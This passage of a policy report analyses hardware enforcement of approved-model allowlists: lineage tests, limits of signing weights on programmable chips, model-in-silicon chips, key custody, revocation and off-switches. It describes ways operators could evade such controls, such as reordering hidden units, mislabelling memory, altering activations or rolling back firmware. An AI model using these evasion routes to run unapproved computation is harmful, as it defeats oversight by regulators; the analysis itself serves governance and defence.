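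Zhu and colleagues use a statistical test to check whether two models were trained independently. Training normally starts from random weights, so two models that started separately would have similar hidden units in the same positions only by chance. But a fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's order. The test measures how closely two models match, then randomly reorders the hidden units in one of them and measures again. With independent models, there is a 1% chance that the original order matches better than all of 99 random ones. A faster version pairs the most similar units and checks whether they are in the same positions.

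The first version of the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models. One of the models had received further training on 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the amount used to train its parent. An owner can defeat this version by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning. A second version aligns the units before comparing them and also works on models with different layouts. It gave near-zero values for every related pair tested, and its values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread out as they should be, but it lacks the first version's exact mathematical guarantee.

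Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples weights at fixed positions, so it downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It also compares features such as how widely the weights vary in each layer. In their main test, it found the right parent for all 13 derivatives and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.8%, and the tool could miss up to about 21% of derivatives. These limits are rough because many of the pairs share a model. Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026, so a 2.8% false-alarm rate across all of them would mean about 80,000 false alarms.

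When the weights are secret, a tester can examine only the outputs. Nikolić and colleagues measure how often a suspect model agrees with a possible parent, and compare this with how often it agrees with unrelated control models. In tests on over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the real ones. Using more prompts helped them find more relatives but also produced more false alarms, because the test picked up similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls on the more varied of their two collections, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real.

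Other recent work has found weaknesses in earlier fingerprints, which are measurements meant to identify a model's family:

- *SELF* (2025) reports that two earlier methods missed some fine-tuned relatives of Llama 2 7B, while its own method found them.
- *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that existing methods could fail after further training on very different data, because they largely tracked the subject of the training text instead of ancestry.
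- *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) warns that small models may look related by coincidence.

The last of these also started a public dispute. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, it found a correlation of 0.927 between certain measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated models had correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied copying Qwen. People argued over the number for days before anyone compared it with that range, and there was no neutral party to repeat the analysis.

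A developer can get stronger evidence by preparing in advance. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact statistical tests for a developer that knows the order of its own training data. The tests take substantial resources to run, and outsiders can use them only if the developer discloses at least part of that order. *FPEdit* (2025) edits a small part of a model so that the model gives a distinctive reply to a secret phrase. It reports no false positives, but the fingerprint is less likely to survive the more the model is merged with one that lacks it. Such a fingerprint works much like a harmless backdoor and is an example of a local edit that changes a model's response to a rare input.

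These error rates might not hold against a determined opponent. Nikolić and colleagues tested only models whose makers were not trying to evade detection, and Bin Adil and Aamir exclude opponents willing to do a lot of retraining.

### Why related models can differ in safety

Even a perfect lineage test would not show that a derivative deserves its parent's approval. If someone trains away an approved model's safeguards, the result is still a descendant, and a lineage test should identify it as one. An allowlist that accepted all descendants would therefore admit the models it was meant to keep out, without their owners having to disguise them.

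Closely related models can differ in safety, and a distilled model can have its teacher's dangerous abilities even though Zhu and colleagues count it as independent. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no test based on weights can detect the connection between a distilled model and its teacher.

Lineage is more useful for deciding which models to examine. If evaluators find a backdoor in an approved model, its descendants may have it too. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using their test to find models derived from one with a known problem, so that an organization can withdraw or retrain them. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary inspection, which is much less serious than approving a dangerous model.

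### Matching the test to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run only the files that the authority examined | Exact hash | Rejects harmless variants |
| Extend approval to a compressed copy | Repeat the conversion and compare hashes, or weight distances if the tool's results vary slightly | Needs the original weights and settings, and a small hostile change might fit within a tolerance |
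| Check that an honest conversion hasn't damaged a model | Output comparison | Misses rare triggers |
| Decide whether a fine-tuned model is acceptable | Named safety tests on the new model | Covers only the chosen properties |
| Find derivatives of a model with a newly discovered flaw | Lineage test | Misses distilled models and can raise false alarms |

Weight distance is more useful for checking a compressed copy than a fine-tuned one because the authority can compress the original itself and compare the two copies. It can then limit the distance between them to far less than the rounding caused by compression. It has no such copy to compare with a fine-tuned model unless it repeats the training.

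Apart from the hash, these tests are poorly suited to a chip that must decide in seconds whether to run a model. They need the original model for comparison, a secret set of prompts or a database of possible parents, and a person must judge some of the results. The authority could run the tests beforehand and sign the hash of each new file that passes, much as Sadeghi and Stüble's third party would certify a configuration. The chip would still accept only files that exactly match a signed hash, so derivatives would still have to queue for approval.

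## Whether approving weights limits what a programmable chip computes

A programmable chip may still be able to run unapproved models even if it refuses to load any weights except those whose hashes an authority has signed. The restriction depends on three assumptions that are doubtful on such a chip: that the chip can tell weights from other data, that approved weights determine how a model behaves, and that no other program the chip permits can do the same computation as an unapproved model.

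### Telling weights from other data

An accelerator receives only arrays of numbers and instructions for combining them, not a labelled model file. Calling one of those arrays "weights" is an interpretation of what the program is doing.

A very simple weather model shows why the numbers don't settle the matter. Three places in a row have temperatures of 10, 20 and 60 degrees. In each time step, heat spreads between neighbours according to this table:

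| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New temperature at place 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| New temperature at place 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| New temperature at place 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the table by the temperatures gives 12, 26 and 52. A neural network layer computes *f*(*Wx* + *b*). If *b* is zero and *f* leaves its input unchanged, a layer with these nine numbers as its weights does the same multiplication. The same kernel could run both, and the chip would have no way to distinguish a temperature forecast from part of a network.

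Real forecasting software has large tables of this kind too. Some global weather models repeatedly convert a map of the atmosphere into a sum of waves and back, which involves multiplying by large tables of coefficients. Like weights during inference, these coefficients stay the same from one step to the next. A rule that treated every large, unchanging table as a model would block some weather forecasts.

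The simplest solution is for the operator to label the arrays. In the workload-certificate scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, the operator states whether a job is training or inference and which memory locations will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. This works well with honest operators, but a dishonest one could mislabel the arrays, so the chip's system software can't rely on the labels alone.

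Baker and colleagues suggest checking the labels against the program's structure and the movement of data through the cluster. In training, for example, the chips regularly combine their results, and the weights are involved in that exchange. But Baker and colleagues list making such checks work against deliberate disguise as an open research problem, even for trustworthy system software that can already read the kernels and memory. More access would therefore not be enough, because the software would still have to determine what the numbers are for.

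Another proposed method avoids some of this interpretation. A verifier could send a cluster enough known data to fill most of its memory, then check that the cluster can return it. If the known data were the approved weights, there would be little room for another model. But if those weights took up 70 of a chip's 80 gigabytes, the remaining 10 could still hold a model with 20 billion weights at 4 bits each. The method also doesn't help when the cluster is running a weather simulation, because the simulation needs that memory.

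### What approved weights leave open

Even if a chip could identify weights perfectly, they are only one of the things that determine a model's output:

*y* = *F*(*W*, *C*, *x*, *r*)

Here *W* is the weights, *C* is the code that uses them, *x* is the input and *r* is any random numbers used to choose between words. A hash of the weights fixes *W* but not *C*, *x* or *r*.

Apart from the weights, the input has the most obvious effect on what the chip computes. The same weights can translate a contract, play a character in a game or write software, depending on the prompt. A prompt can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. If a developer removed certain chemistry papers from the training data, the model may still be able to use one that a user pastes in. An approval based on what the model learned in training would not account for knowledge supplied this way.

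Adapters change what a model does without changing its approved file. Checking each adapter's hash would help, but operators can add several adapters to the same weight matrix, and testing each one separately would not show how they behave together.

Code can have a similar effect without any adapter file. As a model runs, each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers called activations, and some researchers study models by changing them. Suppose the code adds a fixed list *v* inside a layer, just before the function *f*:

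*f*(*Wx* + *b* + *v*) = *f*(*Wx* + (*b* + *v*))

The result is the same as replacing the learned numbers *b* with *b* + *v*. The weights file keeps its approved hash, but the chip computes what an altered file would have produced. For changes of this kind, the difference between editing weights and editing code is partly a matter of where the change is stored.

The software around a model, often called scaffolding, can also make it more capable without changing the weights or the code on the accelerator. It can do this just by generating many answers and keeping the best. If a model solves a certain problem in 2% of attempts, and the software can recognise a correct answer, 100 independent attempts give it an 87% chance of success.

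Scaffolding can also control which model answers a query. Baker and colleagues describe how an operator's code could send safety-related queries to a safer model. Testing the whole system might then reveal little about the model that answers all the other queries.

They consider this easier to detect than backdoors in general. An auditor can sample the inputs the code actually processed and look for misbehaviour on those, without having to prove that the code could never misbehave. But this method checks past activity, so it is less useful for a chip that must decide whether to run something now.

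### What an approval has to cover

An approval should cover whatever the operator could change to turn the tested model into a different one. It can't cover everything that affects the output, because nobody can list in advance every question users may ask.

| What changes the behaviour | Should the approval cover it? | What this would require |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | Yes | A signature for each permitted combination of model and adapters |
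| Code that runs the model, including any changes to activations | Yes | Signed kernels and settings, with a new approval after each relevant update |
| Built-in instructions and safety filters | Yes, if the model's safety depends on them | Evidence that they were active, as well as their hashes |
| Users' prompts | No | Safety tests that allow for hostile prompts |
| Tools and other scaffolding | Usually not on the chip | Safety tests with strong tools, and separate rules for the operator |

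The chip mostly cannot control scaffolding, because scaffolding often runs on ordinary CPUs, possibly in another building. The accelerator receives only the requests that the scaffolding sends. An authority could forbid a company to connect a model to certain tools, but it would have to enforce that rule on the company rather than through the chip.

So the authority would need to approve a computation, made up of the weights, any adapters and the code that combines them. It could put the hashes of these parts in one tree and sign the root. This signature would mean much more than a signature on the weights, but it would go out of date much sooner, because engineers keep changing the code to fix bugs and make it faster, while the weights stay the same after release.

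### A chip that must still forecast the weather

Signing the complete computation would control how an approved model runs, but it would not by itself stop an operator from running something else. For example, a weather institute's accelerators might have an empty allowlist. They should then run no AI models, but they must still run any forecasting program that the institute's scientists write.

Those programs need to read numbers from memory, multiply, add and compare them, store the results and repeat. A simple neural network needs nothing more, since its layers multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. Language models also need exponentials, but so do common formulas for how much water vapour the air can hold. A chip that can run whatever weather code the scientists write can therefore do the arithmetic of an unapproved model. The check on weights would never apply, because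 the chip would not recognise any of the program's data as weights.

The designer could reserve the chip's fastest low-precision circuits for approved models. This would slow unapproved models, but other circuits could still do the same arithmetic. It would also slow the work of forecasters who use lower precision to save time.

The designer also cannot rely on a program that inspects other programs to always give the right answer. A theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real chips lack, but checking every possible state of 80 gigabytes of memory is still infeasible.

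Rice's theorem does not rule out a cautious inspector that rejects every program it doesn't understand. Its usefulness would depend on how much legitimate work it rejected. An authority could approve each kernel individually, approve only known software, or apply the rule only to work that operators declare as AI.

One option is for the chip to run only kernels with a valid signature. But signing kernels one at a time achieves little, because a kernel that multiplies two matrices is useful for both forecasting and language models. The authority would therefore have to approve the whole program, including the order of the kernels and which data each one may use.

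The weather institute would have this problem every day, because its scientists change their code constantly and compilers often generate new kernels for a particular chip or table size. If ten programmers each tested 20 new versions a day, they would need 200 signatures daily. One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is that hardware guarantees should not significantly impede development or debugging, and having a person review each version would clearly not meet it. Automatic approval would be quicker, but it would require a reliable inspector, which nobody has.

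The authority could instead sign only complete releases of widely used programs. This would hardly affect an institute that ran a standard forecasting package every morning, but a university group testing a new way to represent clouds would have to wait for approval or find other computers. The policy would favor established programs over new ones, whatever their scientific merit.

The approved software would also have to limit what users can compute. If it included a general tool such as PyTorch, users could write and run programs that the authority had not approved. A forecasting package that accepts only measurements and a few settings is much easier to control.

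A bug in an approved program might also let users run other code. Every fix would need a new approval, and any delay would leave the flaw open. Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines of code and that people found more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities in it in recent years, despite decades of scrutiny. They are more hopeful about small, specialised system software. Some open-source hypervisors, which keep the virtual machines on a computer separate, have only tens of thousands of lines.

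Limiting the rule to declared AI work is the easiest option for the institute, which would only have to declare its forecasts as non-AI work. The chip would check the weights of declared models and run everything else without checking it. This could prevent mistakes and help honest companies show that they comply, but it would not stop someone who made a false declaration.

An inspector could check some of the declarations. Baker and colleagues list several approaches for data centers that also do non-AI work:

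- The operator could move the work to other kinds of chip, such as CPUs, though this might be slower and would require rewriting some programs.
- The operator could do the job with a neural network, so that the inspector can treat it as AI work. Some forecasters already use such networks, but they can't replace every kind of simulation.
- The inspector could examine the code or the movement of data to classify the work as non-AI.
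- The inspector could rerun parts of the simulation and compare the results.
- If the work is not sensitive, the operator could simply show it to the inspector.

Rerunning a simulation can be practical because an inspector can check a random sample of it. Suppose the institute saves the state of a ten-day forecast every hour, dividing it into 240 segments. An inspector who reran 12 random segments would repeat 5% of the work. If 10% of the segments were false, the sample would have about a 72% chance of including at least one. The institute would have to keep the saved states, make its results reproducible and let someone else use its code.

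The rerun would show that the forecast took place, but not that the chips did nothing else in the meantime. To check that, the inspector would need to know how much computing the forecast should have used. That is hard to judge from running time alone, because Baker and colleagues report that a chip may use anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its capacity, depending on the task and how well the chip is programmed. Their methods target very large projects, so they could also miss a forbidden model that needed only a few chips.

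The declared-work rule is the only one of the three that leaves science largely undisturbed, but it is also the weakest against a determined operator. Requiring approval for all code would be much stronger, but users of a general-purpose computer would then need permission to run each new program. That might be acceptable in a data center that only serves a few AI models, but it would greatly hinder research on chips that scientists share.

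### Approving the form of a program

A less rigid kind of code approval would fix a program's structure and leave some parts for the user to fill in. Baker and colleagues work out an example for training. In ordinary training, each new set of weights is the old set plus a correction calculated from the gradients, which describe how changing each weight would affect the model's error:

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

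The verifier would require separate functions for running the model, calculating the gradient *g* and calculating the correction *u*. It would connect these functions itself and block any other communication between them. It could also replace the operator's gradient function with one it already trusts and compare the results. To keep the calculation of *u* simple, it might limit that function to 10,000 characters of code.

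This would stop an operator from claiming that a program trains a model when it only copies in weights prepared elsewhere. Most of the program would have little room for hidden behaviour, so the verifier could concentrate on the function that runs the model. But that function matters most for enforcing an allowlist, and it is also where developers try out new designs.

The operator might have to submit two versions of the code, one written for inspection and one optimized for speed, and the verifier would have to confirm that they give similar enough results. Baker and colleagues also consider mathematical proofs that the code behaves in certain ways, which could severely restrict how programmers write it, and inspection by an AI system, which can make mistakes.

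Examining the kernels as they run would not avoid these problems. Baker and colleagues describe using a cluster's internal traffic to verify that it ran only the declared code as "an unsolved problem". They present two possible approaches, in which a verifier either predicts from the declared code what the kernels should contain or reconstructs the code from the kernels.

### A secure module for weights

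Much of this difficulty arises because users can supply their own code. A hardware designer could prevent that with a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores a model's weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which areas of AI security matter most. The module ranked eighth in the resulting top ten, and confidential computing ranked fourth. The module's stated purpose is to protect weights against theft or misuse.

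The most useful version of the module for an allowlist would also do all the computing on the weights and have a very small interface. It would accept a signed model, take in text and return text. Users could not run their own kernels on it or read its memory. The weights would arrive through their own channel, and only the module's own signed code could use them, so the module would not have to infer which arrays were weights.

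A small interface would also be much easier to monitor. Baker and colleagues consider devices that record the traffic between AI servers at rates on the order of 100 gigabytes per second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in about 10 seconds. A stream of text at 17,000 tokens per second, from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, would take about 320 days to fill the same drive. An operator could realistically keep a complete record of what went in and out, although users might object.

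Even with the module, prompts and scaffolding could still change what the model does. Users could not fine-tune a model inside the module, examine the model's activations or try a new architecture that the module's code did not support. They could forecast the weather on it only with an approved neural network. A module flexible enough to do all these things would need a wider interface, which would bring back the problem of approving code.

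The module would also restrict only what runs inside it, so a company that put its best model in one could still run unapproved models on ordinary GPUs outside it.

### Chips with the model built in

The Canadian start-up Taalas has gone further and built a chip around a single model. Its HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The Next Platform (2026) quotes the company as saying that the weights are in mask ROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes when making the chip. A second, rewritable memory helps store the data the model needs from the current conversation.

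The HC1's attraction is speed. It does not have to move weights from memory to the arithmetic units, which takes up much of an ordinary accelerator's time and energy. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company announcement, Taalas co-founder Bajic claims 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative. The chip supposedly also costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. Taalas measured the chip's speed itself, and the comparison covers only this one small model.

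heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes a chip that can run only Llama 3.1 8B. The base weights are part of the silicon, so the operator could not replace them after a check. An authority enforcing an allowlist could therefore approve the design before manufacture and would not need to check the base weights again.

That doesn't fix the model's behaviour completely. According to Bajic, customers can change how much text the model considers at once and can fine-tune it with adapters. The chip would still need to check signatures on adapters, or the manufacturer would have to leave adapters out. XPU.pub's *Han Solo frozen in Carbonite* mentions two further sources of flexibility, layer maps and codebooks. If operators could change either after manufacture, the approval would have to cover it too.

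The chip's speed also makes scaffolding more powerful. At 17,000 tokens per second, a user could generate 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each in about six seconds. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts would have an 87% chance of solving it at least once in those 100 answers. An authority that tested the model on slower hardware, with only a few attempts at each problem, might underestimate what it could do.

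This approach gives up much of a chip's flexibility. Bajic says that Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into a chip, and a software update can't replace the model in an existing one. If evaluators found a serious flaw in the model, the owner would have to try correcting it with an adapter or stop using the chip. The HC1 also stores its weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit formats, which Bajic concedes reduces answer quality. The company planned to use a standard 4-bit format in its second generation.

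Size is another constraint. Taalas lists the HC1 as a "Technology Demonstrator" with an area of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one piece. At 8 billion weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips. When Taalas announced the HC1, Bajic expected the planned second generation to hold considerably more weights per chip and to run a frontier model. The Llama model inside the HC1 dates from 2024 and is small. Heise online notes that a compressed version runs, though slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

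A fixed chip would suit a company that serves the same approved model to millions of people and can replace its hardware when the model goes out of date, but not researchers or anyone who needs a new model every few weeks. Fixing the model in hardware can guarantee what one chip runs, but it is a poor way to restrict everyone's computing because people who want flexibility will keep buying programmable chips.

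The chip maker AMD has bought Taalas for up to $2.9 billion, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, but has not announced which products will use Taalas's designs or when. AMD, the first large company to adopt the technology, plans to combine the designs with its programmable Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). A data center with such a system would have some chips that can run only one model and others that can still run any model that fits.

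## Who signs approved models, how keys are held and how approval is withdrawn

Whatever an approval covers, someone has to grant it, and every chip has to know whose signature to accept. It is easy to imagine the signing authority as a single body, but running an allowlist involves four powers that different organisations could hold:

1. Judging a model means deciding whether it meets the standard.
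2. Signing it means using the private key that makes a chip accept the decision.
3. Updating the chip's rules includes changing which keys the chip accepts.
4. Disabling a chip stops it from running anything, for example because its owner has broken the rules.

The third power, updating the rules, is the greatest. A thief with the signing key can approve any model, but someone who can update the rules can replace that key with their own or remove the check altogether.

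*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a system in which a regulator signs the licences that let chips work, and each chip checks them with the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware, which the chipmaker signs. The chipmaker could therefore replace the regulator's key with its own and take control of licensing. Anyone who stole the chipmaker's signing key or bribed the right employee could do the same.

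Giving the signing key to an independent regulator achieves little if the chipmaker alone can rewrite the firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could require approval from different parties. In their design, an update could also change the rules for accepting later updates. The approving parties could then admit a new member, but a majority could also shut out everyone else, so such changes should require the widest agreement.

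### Who could hold each power

| Power | Chipmaker | National regulator | Competing certifiers | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging models | Sells chips to the applicants | Can demand evidence by law | Fast, but may compete by being lenient | Slow, and members may withhold evidence |
| Signing approvals | Already runs a signing system | Answers to national courts | More keys for thieves to target | Can divide the key among its members |
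| Updating the rules | Already signs the firmware | Needs the chipmaker's help | May issue conflicting rules | Hard for one state to abuse, but easy to block |
| Disabling chips | Might use it in a commercial dispute | Can act under a court order | No obvious right to do so | May be too slow in an emergency |

Petrie thinks chipmakers probably should not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest. They might, for example, approve a customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. He would still let them distribute licences that a regulator has approved, since they already have the servers. An allowlist would worsen the conflict, because a chipmaker that develops its own models, as NVIDIA does, would be judging its competitors' models.

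Competing certifiers could share the work, but if one signature is enough, a developer can keep applying until one of them approves the model. If five certifiers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous model, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one approved it. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring two certifiers to agree and by removing those that approve models too readily.

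An international body seems better suited to setting the rules than to judging individual models, since rule changes are rare and affect every member. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes that states jointly set and update the rules on chips. States that distrust each other would still argue over who holds the keys.

In one plausible division of roles, certifiers would test models and a national regulator would sign the approvals. A wider group that included the chipmaker would approve firmware and rule changes, and the regulator would need a court order to disable a chip.

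### Keeping the keys

An authority that signs models every day has to keep its private key readily accessible, which exposes the key to theft. The usual remedy is a hierarchy of keys. The root key stays in a vault, on a machine with no network connection. Staff use it a few times a year to sign certificates for intermediate keys, and use those keys for the daily signing. A chip needs to store only the root public key. It uses this to check the intermediate key's certificate, then uses the public key in that certificate to check the model's signature.

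If someone steals an intermediate key, the authority can revoke it and use the root key to certify a new one. It must then re-sign every model it approved with the old key, because a chip can't distinguish the authority's signatures from the thief's.

Authorities can keep their keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without releasing the key. This makes the key very hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer connected to the module may still be able to use it to sign a forbidden model.

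A threshold signature deals with this by splitting the private key into shares among *n* holders, at least *m* of whom must take part to produce a signature. The result looks like an ordinary signature, so the chip still needs only one public key. More simply, the chip can store all *n* holders' public keys and count valid signatures. Petrie suggests a version for licences in which several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, must sign.

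Suppose any three of five holders can sign, and each share has an independent 5% chance of compromise in a given year. These numbers are only illustrative. The chance that an attacker gets at least three shares is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three of the five holders, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The result is about 0.12%, roughly one-fortieth of the risk with a single key.

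Requiring more signatures lowers this risk further, but it also makes deadlock more likely. If each holder has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable or refusing to sign when the authority needs them, the trade-off looks like this:

| Signatures needed | Chance that an attacker gets enough shares | Chance that the group cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
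| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Deadlock is unsafe because the group may need to sign an urgent security fix or withdraw a dangerous model. An authority could set a different threshold for each action. For instance, two holders could suspend a model for a week, three could approve one, and four could change the rules. However, the low threshold for suspension would let an attacker with two shares take a widely used model out of service.

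The calculation also assumes that the holders' risks are independent, which is doubtful. If all five used the same brand of security module, and there were a 1% chance of a flaw that exposed every share, the overall risk would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Five agencies in one country might all have to obey the same secret order. The holders might also rely on the same evaluation report, and if it were wrong, they would all approve a dangerous model in good faith.

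Losing a key can be as serious as having it stolen. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a later paper by Petrie, notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy of a licensing key, the chips that depend on it would permanently stop working. It recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places, although each backup is another target for thieves. It also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft.

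### Withdrawing an approval

An authority might withdraw an approval because evaluators found a flaw in the model, or because someone signed it with a stolen key. The signature remains mathematically valid, so the chip needs another way to detect the withdrawal.

The authority could publish a revocation list containing the hashes of withdrawn models. The list would be small, since a million SHA-256 hashes take 32 megabytes. But an operator who wanted to keep running a withdrawn model could choose not to load the new list. To prevent this, the chip would have to stop running models when its list got too old.

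If the authority signs each approval for only, say, 30 days, it can withdraw the approval by not renewing it and doesn't need a list of withdrawn approvals. As with an operating licence, enforcement would be delayed, by 15 days on average if withdrawals come at random times. The chip would need a clock that its owner could not set back, and a long outage at the authority would gradually stop every approved model as approvals expired.

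An online check is the fastest way to withdraw approval. Before loading a model, the chip sends the model's hash and a random number to the authority, which returns a signed answer. A withdrawal takes effect at the next check. However, even a short outage could prevent chips everywhere from loading models, and the authority would learn which models each customer runs and when.

An operator might also try to restore firmware or a revocation list from before the withdrawal, either of which would still have a valid signature. Rollback protection blocks old firmware with a stored version number that can only go up, which Petrie calls a "ratchet". He wants chips to attest that their ratchets have moved, because owners could otherwise keep exploiting a flawed release indefinitely.

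A ratchet can use eFuses, which are links in the chip that burn out permanently. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused ones. If each update used one fuse, 100 fuses would last more than eight years with monthly updates but just over three months with daily ones. Frequent changes to an approval list would therefore need another kind of memory, which the chip could rewrite but the owner could not restore to an earlier state.

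### Offline licensing

RAND's offline licensing, which Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes a chip's permission run out after a certain amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, divide it into three parts: a licence that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data transfers, energy or clock cycles. Intel already sells licences, called Intel On Demand, that unlock extra functions on some of its chips, though its customers have much less reason to attack the mechanism than users of restricted AI chips would.

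Petrie designed a minimal version that could be installed as a firmware update. The regulator signs each licence, which contains a device number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip accepts a licence only if the signature is valid, the device number matches its own and the licence number is higher than any it has used before. These checks stop owners from forging licences, sharing one among several chips or using one twice. The chip then counts down its cycles and halts at zero unless it has another licence.

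In Petrie's example, a licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week's work for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second. Counting cycles avoids the need for a trusted calendar, but a licence lasts longer on a chip that its owner seldom uses. An owner could also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator could demand attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. He estimated in 2024 that a robust version of the scheme might take six months to develop, but warned that it would remain open to physical attacks.

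The authority could enforce an allowlist by adding a model's hash to each licence, so that each licence would let one chip run one model for a week. It could withdraw a model by refusing further licences for it, while continuing to license the same chip for other models.

### Isolated networks

Some organisations keep their most sensitive computers off the internet, as a defence laboratory might to protect classified data. Chips in these computers cannot use online checks, and they do not receive new revocation lists automatically.

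Petrie's licences can reach chips on an isolated network because each licence is a small signed file. The owner collects the chips' device numbers and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary. Someone then carries the licence files into the network on a storage device, and the chips check the signatures without an outside connection.

News of a withdrawal has to arrive the same way. If the laboratory brings in enough licences for 90 days of continuous use, it can keep running a withdrawn model for most of that time. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but require more visits, and each visit is a chance for malware to get in. Proof that a chip has used its old licences would also have to leave the network, which some secure sites might not allow.

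The authority could accept a longer delay at sites it can inspect. It could also require someone there to delete a withdrawn model by hand, but the chip would not enforce this.

### Embedded off-switches

A single licence check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie instead proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the accelerator. Each one controls a simple but necessary function, such as routing data, and stops performing it when its permission runs out.

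Every block starts with no allowance when the chip powers on. It generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to the authorising body. That body signs a licence for that number, and the block increases its allowance once it has checked the signature. An old licence does not work because it was signed for an earlier number. Petrie chose expiring permission over a shutdown command because nobody can reliably send a command to a chip that is hidden, shielded and offline.

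Petrie's design, which has not been built, stores the public key for checking licences in mask ROM, the same kind of read-only memory that holds the weights in Taalas's HC1. Nobody can replace the key later, and since it is public, there is no secret on the chip to steal. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks that check licences without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100's area. The design is meant for future chips because it cannot be added to existing ones.

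On an isolated network, it would be harder to use than offline licensing. After every restart, someone would have to carry the new random numbers out and bring the licences back. For 1,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, the numbers would total about 160 megabytes, which fits easily on a memory stick, but the chips would be idle until the courier returned. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time for a satellite link or a courier if the network fails.

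### What happened with Secure Boot

Personal computers are the best precedent for a signing system on this scale. Most use UEFI, a standard for the firmware that starts the machine, and UEFI's version of secure boot has come with Windows since Windows 8. Microsoft (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys for secure boot, with a platform key at the top that typically belongs to the PC maker. Anyone who holds one of the key enrolment keys below it can change the lists of allowed and revoked signatures. All Windows PCs have carried the same Microsoft certificates, and Microsoft issues the revocations.

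Microsoft also signs other companies' boot loaders, the programs that start an operating system. One reader commenting on OSnews' *The original Secure Boot certificates are about to expire* objects that rival operating systems should not depend on Microsoft. AI developers might similarly object if a competitor signed approvals for their models.

Revocation proved necessary for Secure Boot. BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023, got past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines by exploiting flaws in older boot loaders. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft: Don't panic if you missed the Windows 11 Secure Boot update* (2026), this worked until Microsoft revoked the vulnerable boot loaders' signatures. An approved model with a newly discovered flaw would likewise remain approved until its signature was revoked.

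The original certificates dated from 2011 and began to expire in 2026. The key that authorises changes to the two lists expired on June 24, the certificate for other companies' software on June 27, and the one for Windows' own boot loader on October 19. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the 2023 replacements still starts and installs ordinary updates, but no longer receives revocations or fixes for the start-up process.

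Microsoft had been replacing the certificates since 2024. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) quotes a Microsoft director calling the work "one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts across the Windows ecosystem". Many PCs still lacked the new certificates when the first deadline passed. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026) reports that some needed new firmware from their makers before they could take the update, and that Microsoft paused it on others because of known faults. Machines that had been offline for months could still get the certificates when they reconnected.

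Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) describes an administrator with more than 7,000 HP laptops. Forcing the new certificates onto one test machine made it require its disk-encryption recovery key every time. Reverting to older firmware fixed this. Strict rollback protection, which an allowlist would need, could have prevented that fix.

### What carries over to models

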